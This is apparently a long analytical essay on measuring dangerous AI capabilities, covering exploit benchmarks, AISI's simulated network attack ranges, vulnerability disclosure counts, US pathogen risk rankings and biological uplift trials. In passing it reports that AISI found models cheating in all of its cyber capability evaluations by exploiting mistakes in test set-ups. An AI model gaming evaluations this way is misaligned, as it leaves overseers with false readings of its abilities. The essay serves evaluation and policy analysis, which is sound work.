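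In the original paper, the best systems succeeded on about 20% of tasks in the main version. This was respectable, given that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report, but it suggested that models were still unreliable. Epoch AI now scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 74% and suspects that the strongest models have essentially reached the ceiling. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. If any crash counts, even one from the wrong flaw, frontier models succeed on more than 95% of tasks.

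A low score on a test like CyberGym is fairly good evidence of safety, because a model that can't trigger a flaw after reading a description of it is unlikely to write an exploit for it. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, so CyberGym was more useful for judging risk when models were failing it.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, gives the model a larger task. The model must find a flaw, trigger it and then repair it, in a test set of 920 flaws from 139 projects. Models were good at writing repairs but still had trouble finding and triggering the flaws. "E2E" stands for "end-to-end", which here means from discovery to repair. In tests of attacks, the phrase usually means from a first foothold to a compromised network, so two "end-to-end" scores can measure almost opposite skills.

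### What changed between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview improved much more at later steps than at earlier ones. In one test, Carlini and colleagues ran models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input). They graded the worst crash from each attempt on a five-tier scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete hijack of the program's control flow, where the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

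Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a little over twice as many as either older model, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also achieved ten full hijacks, the top tier, which neither older model reached. All ten were on fully patched software.

Those ten hijacks came from only about 0.14% of the entry points, but an attacker might need just one hijack and would care more about which programs were affected than about the percentage. The low rate is more reassuring to someone defending one particular program, but still not very reassuring, because the test allowed only one attempt at each entry point.

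The gap was even bigger in the Firefox test. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Anthropic then tested whether models could turn these flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Counting register control as success would raise its total to 210.

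Cheng and colleagues write that all the language models they tested can reach or trigger the flaws they are given, and that the Firefox work had suggested the same. If success had meant only triggering a flaw, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might have looked equally capable. However, the exploits in this test ran in a JavaScript shell, which is the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. To take over somebody's computer, an attacker would also have to escape the browser's sandbox. In separate work, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that did this by chaining four flaws together, but that doesn't mean it could have done so with each of the 181.

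ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, is one of two newer tests that cover more of the path to a usable exploit. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and awards credit for 16 capabilities, up to running arbitrary code outside V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview did this on 21 of the flaws. No other model did so in the standard set-up, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary set-up.

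ExploitGym tests models on 898 known flaws with a two-hour limit, and its standard version turns off some security protections. To succeed, a model has to run code it shouldn't be able to run and use it to fetch a secret string. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw. Under this rule, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15, a ratio of about ten to one. Without the judge's check, the numbers were 226 and 36, or about six to one. The strict rule is better for measuring skill at exploiting a given flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

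Scores on both tests have risen quickly since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym with its safeguards off, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym's designers estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow code execution, so 42.4% is roughly two thirds of the highest possible score.

Some of these old flaws may have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI therefore built another test for exploit development covering June to August 2026, and Anthropic has shifted its focus to previously undiscovered flaws. Undiscovered flaws can't have been described in the training data, but testers don't know how many there are, so they can't calculate what share of them a model finds.

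Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a test of this newer kind, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on Hard (17%) than on Medium (15%). This might be due to chance, or the labels might not match what models find difficult. If they don't match, that would be a problem for Irregular's proposal to rate a model by the difficulty level at which its success rate falls below a cut-off, because the rate may not fall steadily as the labelled difficulty rises.

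### AISI's simulated company networks

AISI's cyber ranges test the last step, compromise. A range is a simulated computer network, and the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on it without human help. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range called The Last Ones. This range imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI deliberately left a route to the goal in it.

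AISI made its next ranges harder to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to stay unsolved for much longer than it did.

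GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in news headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both Astra models also devised experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

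This is much stronger evidence of danger than any number of crashes, and AISI believes it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. It shows that the models can put an attack together as well as find flaws. They also couldn't have succeeded by following a path that the designers had left for them.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the hardened Zero Energy network had automated security controls but no security team looking for intruders and shutting them out. A model whose activity is easy to detect for 15 hours might therefore do well in the range but badly against a company with competent security staff on duty overnight. AISI also made a set-up error that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they started with a foothold inside the network.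 AISI plans to test outside and inside starting points separately in its next version.

Other features of the test may have made it harder than a real attack. The models had no internet access, and the network had no employees to trick and no cloud systems to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for the models' technical ability but not for their chance of success against a company that is watching for intruders.

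AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. That makes sense when measuring capability, because safeguards can fail or be removed, but it means the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

Cheating is another reason to look at how a model succeeded. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer from a mistake in the test's set-up, an automatic scorer may record a successful attack. But hackers also exploit unplanned weaknesses in computer systems, so some cheating might be evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. Someone has to read the records of the attempt to decide whether it is.

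### How often reviewers agreed with the model's severity ratings

Mythos Preview also rated the severity of the flaws it found, which matters because it found too many for people to check quickly. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of its reports by hand, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the same pattern held for the unreviewed findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

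This agreement is surprisingly good, since the people Wunder and colleagues surveyed agreed with their own earlier ratings much less often. But Anthropic's reviewers had more information than the survey's short descriptions provided, including a demonstration of the flaw and steps for reproducing it.

The 89% agreement may overstate how well the model judges severity. Anthropic sends the flaws that look most severe to its human reviewers, so the sample probably contains few low-severity reports, and raters who choose mostly between High and Critical will often agree by chance. The reviewers may also have seen the model's rating before choosing their own, which would have drawn them towards it. A better test would hide the model's ratings from reviewers and include reports from every severity level. Even then, agreement would show only that the model judges severity as experts do, not that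 attackers could use the flaws.

The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, got less impressive results from Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had already used other AI tools on it, so this was an unusually hard test. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should not extrapolate from one set of projects to all software.

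### Counts of published flaws

Outside the laboratory, the most quoted evidence is the number of flaws organisations publish. Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing in April, giving Mythos Preview to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft so they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the record before Mythos.

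Epoch AI later revised its June count to about 1,550 and added a July count of about 2,500. It also raised the earlier record from roughly 440 to roughly 490, because organisations keep adding and changing severity scores after publication. July's count was about five times the revised record. The change to the record is small compared with the increase, so disagreements about scoring are unlikely to explain the spike.

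It is less clear how much of the spike reflects a more capable model. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and companies might have found many of the same flaws earlier if they had spent that much looking for them. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Epoch AI's review concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. Counts of published flaws measure how many flaws are found, so they are weakest as evidence of the ability to write exploits, which worried Anthropic most.

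Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly figures for flaws published by all reporting organisations. The number of high and critical flaws rose from 2,926 in March 2026 to 7,995 in November. But the numbers of low- and medium-severity flaws grew about as fast, and high and critical flaws made up 51% of all rated flaws in both months. That share should probably have risen if AI were uncovering an unusually dangerous class of flaw. It looks more as though people are finding many more flaws with the usual mix of severities.

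### How many of the flaws attackers use

Sceptics of these counts point out that attackers use very few published flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of its researchers said that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Talos, a research unit at the networking company Cisco, reached a similar view. It found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws had risen 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Microsoft's October update listed 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had already exploited one.

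A low share of exploited flaws is good evidence that a headline count such as "1,415 flaws" far exceeds the number of imminent attacks. But the number of exploited flaws can still rise even if the share stays low. Epoch AI's data contain about 48,000 published flaws for 2025 and 106,000 for the first eleven months of 2026. If attackers exploited 1% of published flaws in both years, the number of exploited flaws would more than double, from roughly 480 to 1,060.

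Google's figures fit that picture better than Talos's do. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Exploitation has grown by almost 100%, according to Google figures cited in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). The figures of 37% and nearly 100% could both be accurate, because the organisations use different records of attacks and CISA's catalogue is selective.

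The exploited share is also weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the model. Defenders presumably found most of the AI-discovered flaws in VulnCheck's figure and reported them to get them fixed. The figure would not include a flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret. And since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a low share might mean that the restrictions worked, rather than that the model was harmless.

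People who take the headline counts seriously also reply that minor flaws can add up. In Alspach (2026), *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, the security executive Rocky Giglio argues that fixing only the flaws with the highest severity scores can leave a backlog of others that attackers may now be able to chain together. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both used Mythos Preview and saw it combine low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits. If models can do this routinely, rating each flaw separately will understate the danger, and a long list of minor flaws is worth worrying about. However, nobody seems to have measured how often real attackers use AI to combine flaws this way.

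Once a flaw is published, defenders also have to fix it before attackers exploit it. Of the flaws that attackers exploit, 71% are first attacked within a week of disclosure, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Defenders are often slower. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws that Verizon detected. Even if 99% of new flaws never matter, defenders have to sort through twice as many to find the other 1% in time.

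### How many of the findings have fixes

A model can also find flaws faster than people fix them. Carlini and colleagues report that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. They attribute this to their own lengthy checking process, in which people validate the most severe reports before maintainers see them, to avoid overloading them.

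The figure shows how little of the model's work had made software safer by then. It is harder to interpret as a measure of the model's danger. A flaw might stay unfixed because it is trivial, because the report is wrong or still waiting for review, or because a few volunteers have hundreds of other reports to handle. If the flaw is trivial or the report is wrong, the headline count exaggerated the danger. Otherwise an attacker could still find the flaw, and a low fix rate makes a capable model more dangerous. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to take a random sample of the unfixed findings and work out how far an attacker could get with each one.

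## How biosecurity ranks pathogens and threats

Health agencies rank pathogens in advance, using evidence from past outbreaks and laboratory work, because nobody can responsibly release a pathogen to see how many people it kills. Software testers, by contrast, can check how severe a flaw is by trying to exploit it on an isolated machine. US agencies keep several pathogen rankings, each for a different purpose. AI companies have borrowed from them to decide which biological help from a model would be most alarming, although the agencies did not design them for that use.

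### What each ranking is for

Risk groups and biosafety levels help laboratories handle organisms safely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, sorts organisms into four risk groups by the harm they could do to people. Risk Group 1 contains organisms that don't make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 4 contains organisms that cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no treatment, such as Ebola virus. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the precautions a laboratory takes. A Risk Group 3 organism usually belongs in a level 3 laboratory, but the numbers can differ because the danger also depends on the experiment.

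These numbers determine how much supervision the work gets. Under a draft policy that NIH (2026) summarised in August, a university's biosafety committee could approve looser containment for a Risk Group 2 organism, but NIH would have to approve the first such request for anything in Risk Group 3 or 4. Universities would report every incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory to NIH, but could usually handle an animal bite in a level 2 laboratory themselves.

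The bioterrorism categories are for public health preparedness. In 1999, Congress began an initiative to prepare the health system for biological attacks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had to decide which agents to prepare for first (Rotz, Khan and colleagues, 2002, *Public Health Assessment of Potential Biological Terrorism Agents*). Category A agents spread easily, kill a large share of their victims, might cause panic, and require special preparation, according to CDC's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases*. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Bioterrorism Diseases* lists them as the agents of anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Category B agents, such as ricin and *Salmonella*, are moderately easy to spread and cause fewer deaths.

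CDC's categories rank agents by how high a priority it was to prepare for them, which depends only partly on severity. Category C contains emerging pathogens, such as Nipah virus, that somebody might engineer for mass spread and that could kill many people, so a category C agent can be deadlier than a category B one.

The select agent list names the agents and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, and the government regulates who may possess, use or transfer them. Apart from a "Tier 1" subset with tighter security rules, the list does not rank agents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the regulations behind the list are the only overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity that carries enforceable penalties.

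Policies on dual-use and gain-of-function research rate experiments. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose but produces results that others could misuse. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided such work into two categories. Category 1 covered nine kinds of experimental outcome, such as making a pathogen more resistant to treatment, but only for listed agents. Category 2 required stricter review and covered experiments likely to enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or to bring back an extinct one.

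### One agent, several ranks

The rankings serve different purposes, so an agent can be near the top of one and missing from another. The table compares four agents and includes the European Medicines Agency (EMA) categories, which appear in *Epidemiology of Pathogens Listed as Potential Bioterrorism Agents, the Netherlands, 2009‒2019*.

| Agent | CDC category | EMA category | Risky experiments under the 2024 US policy |
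|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin | A | I | Category 1 |
| *Coxiella burnetii* (Q fever) | B | I | Category 1 |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | Not named | II | Exempt from Category 1 |
| 1918 influenza virus | Not named | Not named | Category 2 |

Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and NIH puts the bacterium in Risk Group 3. The 2024 policy still exempted it from Category 1, along with HIV, another Risk Group 3 pathogen. For tuberculosis, the risk group and the exemption both make sense, because laboratory staff need protection from it, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it would make a poor weapon.

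CDC puts botulinum toxin in its top category, but the toxin can't pass from person to person, so it has no pandemic potential. CDC's categories leave out the 1918 influenza virus, although it is a select agent and the 2024 policy put any work to recreate it under the stricter review.

The difference over Q fever is harder to interpret. The Dutch study treats category I as EMA's highest risk category, but EMA's headings are partly about treatment. Category I covers major infectious diseases that have a treatment. Category III covers agents with no specific treatment to recommend, including ricin and Nipah virus, so a doctor might reasonably find it more frightening.

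### Named agents or dangerous properties

Each of these schemes has to specify what it covers, by naming agents or by describing the properties or consequences that make an agent dangerous. Biosecurity specialists have argued about this choice for more than a decade.

Lists are easier to enforce. A prosecutor can much more easily prove that a freezer contained the anthrax bacterium than that it contained "an agent capable of serious harm to society". Scientists can also look up whether a rule applies to them before they start work.

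Pathogen control lists go out of date. *Beyond Biosecurity by Taxonomic Lists* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a bacterial strain that causes a disease like anthrax. Scientists identified it in 2010, but the US government did not add it to the select agent list until 2016, and many other control lists still lacked it when the paper came out. List entries can also be too narrow or too broad. The select agent list named only two kinds of influenza A, so work to make another former pandemic strain more dangerous did not require enhanced federal oversight. Some countries' export controls on "SARS-related coronaviruses" may have hindered research on the virus that causes COVID-19 when it was already spreading around the world.

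In a 2009 survey that Millett and colleagues cite, the US policy would not have covered more than two thirds of the life scientists who said their work had dual-use potential. This suggests that the policy's list missed a lot of dual-use work, but much of that work may not have been dangerous, because "dual-use potential" could describe much of modern biology.

A functional definition avoids these gaps by covering anything with the dangerous property, including undiscovered agents. But somebody then has to judge whether an agent has the property, or would have it after an experiment. Millett and colleagues report disagreement over what export rules mean by genes that "endow or enhance" pathogenicity. Godbold and Scholz (2024), in *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern*, write that separating the functions that cause disease from harmless ones "is not simple".

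Companies that make DNA to order face this problem when they screen orders for dangerous sequences. Many compare each order with the genomes of listed organisms. US guidance recommends that they move to screening by function as soon as practicable, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* says that lists may miss newly discovered pathogens and agents designed with AI, but concludes that widespread functional screening is not yet feasible because the prediction tools are immature and the databases are small. Agencies will revise or replace the US government's screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office.

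Millett and colleagues want to keep lists for controlling whole organisms and add other tools for the rest, which seems right. They also suggest a hybrid in which an agent joins a list automatically once scientists find that it has certain properties and that people lack immunity to it. This would shorten the delays, although regulators would still have to choose the right properties in advance.

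### How US research policy has changed since 2024

The US government's first dual-use policy, in 2012, applied to 15 named agents and toxins, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the 2024 policy replaced a short list with broad categories. That description fits Category 2, which covered any pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease. Category 1 still depended on lists, but longer ones that covered every select agent, every Risk Group 4 pathogen and most Risk Group 3 pathogens.

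The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's interim definition, as relayed by the University of Maine, covered work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, and did not depend on a list of agents. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects had been paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. The 2024 policy had exempted the tuberculosis pathogen by name, and the disease had not become more dangerous since.

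The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July and describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for research that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which hosts it infects.

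Suppose a scientist proposes an experiment that might let a mild, unlisted animal virus infect cattle. The 2012 policy would not have applied, and the 2024 policy would have applied only if the virus seemed likely to become a human pandemic threat. The 2026 policy includes a change of host among the seven outcomes and counts losses to farming and trade as societal consequences, so the government might refuse to fund the work even if the virus could never infect a person.

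Whether it did would depend on terms that the policy does not quantify. The policy's example of a public health consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but it does not specify how large a surge. Smaller effects on farming, energy, tourism and health care can also add up to a significant consequence. If the research only "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes, it is potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it once an independent review body has checked that it doesn't meet the full definition. Whether work is banned or fundable therefore depends largely on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of such an outcome or merely could lead to one. Scientists who misjudge this can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

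ASPR describes the policy as "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter controls, says the policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

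The critics are right about the wording, but the review body could make the standard clearer over time. It must report publicly on its recommendations each year, so scientists could learn from past cases what counts as a substantial risk. Until then, a cautious university will probably stop more research than the government intended.

The change is still under way. Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and departments have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already on hold will stay on hold until the agency's own requirements are ready. The policy leaves the select agent rules unchanged, so the US now defines danger by consequence when it funds experiments but still uses a list of named agents to control who may possess them. In its *Request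 for Comment* (2026), NIH asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, especially for genetically modified organisms, but its draft biosafety policy continues to use them.

The new ban mostly doesn't cover AI-designed agents. Purely computational research, including designing novel agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a designed agent that meets its definitions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology. For now, AI companies mostly decide how alarming it is when a model can help with such a design.

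### What AI tests borrow from these rankings

OpenAI's Critical level for biology combines a list with a functional definition by referring to a novel "CDC Class A" agent (CDC's own word is "category"). A novel agent can't already be on CDC's list, so an assessor has to decide which traits it must share with the listed agents. A high death rate is an obvious one. CDC's criteria also include public panic and the need for special preparation. These depend on society as much as on the agent, and no test of a model can measure them.

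Category A also includes agents with very different worst cases. Botulinum toxin harms only the people exposed to it, whereas smallpox could spread around the world. If a model could help an expert develop a new, non-contagious toxin as deadly as botulinum, one assessor might rate the model Critical because botulinum toxin is in category A. Another might rate it lower because they expect a "severe" threat to be contagious.

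The choice of ranking also affects which questions go into a test. Designers who work from category A will write questions about botulism and none about influenza, while those who work from the 2024 policy's definition of pandemic potential will do the opposite. A model that knows a great deal about influenza would look safer on the test built from category A.

Some frameworks separate the worst weapons from lesser ones. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, a model has a hazardous capability if it enables someone without technical expertise to make any chemical or biological weapon, or if it helps experts make a "top-severity" one. So enabling a novice to make a category B weapon would count, but giving an expert the same help might not. This is sensible because experts need less help and there are far fewer of them. But the template doesn't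 define "top-severity", so a developer would have to borrow a ranking or invent one.

Other frameworks separate known threats from novel ones, as OpenAI's does with its High and Critical levels. In a hypothetical test, a developer writes 120 questions on category A agents, 50 on other known agents and 30 on agents that nobody has made. The model answers 48, 35 and 24 of them correctly. The developer treats any score above 50% as alarming.

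| Threats that count | Correct answers | Score | Alarming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A agents | 48 of 120 | 40% | No |
| All known agents | 83 of 170 | 49% | No |
| Novel agents | 24 of 30 | 80% | Yes |
| All agents | 107 of 200 | 54% | Yes |

A developer who tested only known agents would miss the most worrying result. Companies' safety frameworks may have a broader gap of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance. A company can include novel pathogens in its biology tests and still overlook a kind of harm outside its categories.

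The 80% is also the hardest of these scores to trust. A tester can grade answers about known agents against published research, but for an agent that nobody has made, the answer key is itself a prediction. Checking that prediction might require an experiment that the 2026 policy bars the US government from funding. The score could mean only that the model agrees with the experts who wrote the questions. METR's template suggests giving non-experts safe tasks that require similar skills and comparing how well they do with and without the model. Testers can check the results of these tasks, but the developer then has to argue that success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one.

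## Uplift and the reproduction of known information

The comparison suggested in METR's template measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI model than with a stated baseline of tools, information and people that would be available anyway. Most trials use ordinary internet access as the baseline, though some developers now use weaker AI models. The choice of user matters just as much. A model that explains basic laboratory technique might help a history student a great deal and a virologist not at all, so CSIS recommends testing novices, experts, organisations and states separately.

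### Ratios, differences and odds

Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 2% to 6% on a hard task and from 40% to 60% on an easier one. The rate for the hard task triples but rises by only 4 percentage points, while the rate for the easier task rises by 20 points but only 1.5-fold. A company that worries when a success rate at least doubles would worry only about the hard task, and one that worries when it rises by at least 10 points would worry only about the easier task.

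The difference in success rates is the better guide to harm if the trial closely resembles a real attack. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 40 successes at the hard task and 200 at the easier one. But trials use harmless tasks in well-equipped laboratories, so their baseline success rates are probably much higher than a real attacker's. If real attackers succeed once in 10,000 attempts without a model, a 20-point rise is hard to believe, but a threefold rise is not. The ratio may therefore be a better guide to real attacks, although nobody seems to have shown that it is. For a severe enough outcome, even a tiny difference matters. If an attack would kill a million people, raising its chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 adds 200 expected deaths per attempt.

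Many trials report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. The odds are the successes divided by the failures. If the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.25 even though the success rate rose only 1.5-fold. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have succeeded. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would have been about 82%, a 1.6-fold increase.

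### When "the information is already public" settles the matter

A common reply to alarming test results is that the model only repeated what anyone could look up. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The information in the model's answer is already public.
2. Someone who wanted it could find it without the model for about the same effort.
3. If someone could get the same help elsewhere for about the same effort, the model adds nothing to what they can do.
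4. Therefore, the model provides no uplift.

Step 3 almost follows from the definition of uplift, so the dispute is mostly about steps 1 and 2. Whether they are true depends on the kind of help the model gave.

The argument usually works when a model repeats a published fact. A model that lists the symptoms of anthrax is no more useful than an encyclopaedia. But a public fact can still be hard to find, perhaps because it is in an obscure paper or under a technical name that a novice wouldn't think to search for. A tester who already knows the answer and then finds it online has not shown that step 2 is true. A better test would be to give a novice the question and a search engine and see how long they take.

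Gathering scattered facts is a harder case. Each fact may be public, but someone still has to find them all, discard the wrong ones and fit the rest together. A model that does this work increases the number of attackers who end up with the assembled information, because some would otherwise give up after a month. This holds even if, as a defender of the argument can reply, a determined attacker would do the reading anyway.

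There is some evidence that finding the right source is a large part of how models help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices with access to several AI models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with models did better on seven. On the eighth, where the researchers gave participants the key published paper, the two groups scored about the same. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed the need to search the literature. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is weak evidence.

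When a model corrects a user's mistake, it does more than reproduce known information. The answer to "why did my experiment fail?" depends on what the user did, so no publication contains it, even if every textbook explains the general principle. A tutor or members of an online forum could also find the mistake, but an attacker who asks them for help risks making them suspicious.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of responses showing a major correction by 37 percentage points, while rates of independent research and explanation did not change significantly. Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful help they got, while 35% chose explanations of concepts, so people may not notice what helps them most. The 37-point estimate is rough because its 95% confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points and an AI model classified the responses.

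Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people find difficult to write down or teach. Many people find it reassuring because a model can't have read what nobody has written down, and may not be able to teach it through text.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds many of the tests in this field. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't, and a model might reconstruct it.

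This criticism of the term seems right. Their evidence that basic skills are easy to learn is weaker, because it includes the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022. Those students had teachers, whereas an attacker might have to learn alone and in secret.

### What question sets measure

Most evidence about models' biological abilities comes from question sets. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select all the correct ones and no others. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or colleagues, scored about 22%. By 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of these experts.

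The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between models and experts. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, will get a five-statement question fully right about 22% of the time. With 88% accuracy per statement, that rises to about 53%. The score more than doubles, although accuracy on individual statements rises by only 14 percentage points.

Beating experts no longer distinguishes one model from another. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a related test about human pathogens. They all scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference score of 31%. Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored highest, but the company rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable models were already available.

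A high score shows that a model can answer questions written by experts, but not that a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or be able to carry out the advice. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) illustrates how little question sets can settle alone. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards, and said that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

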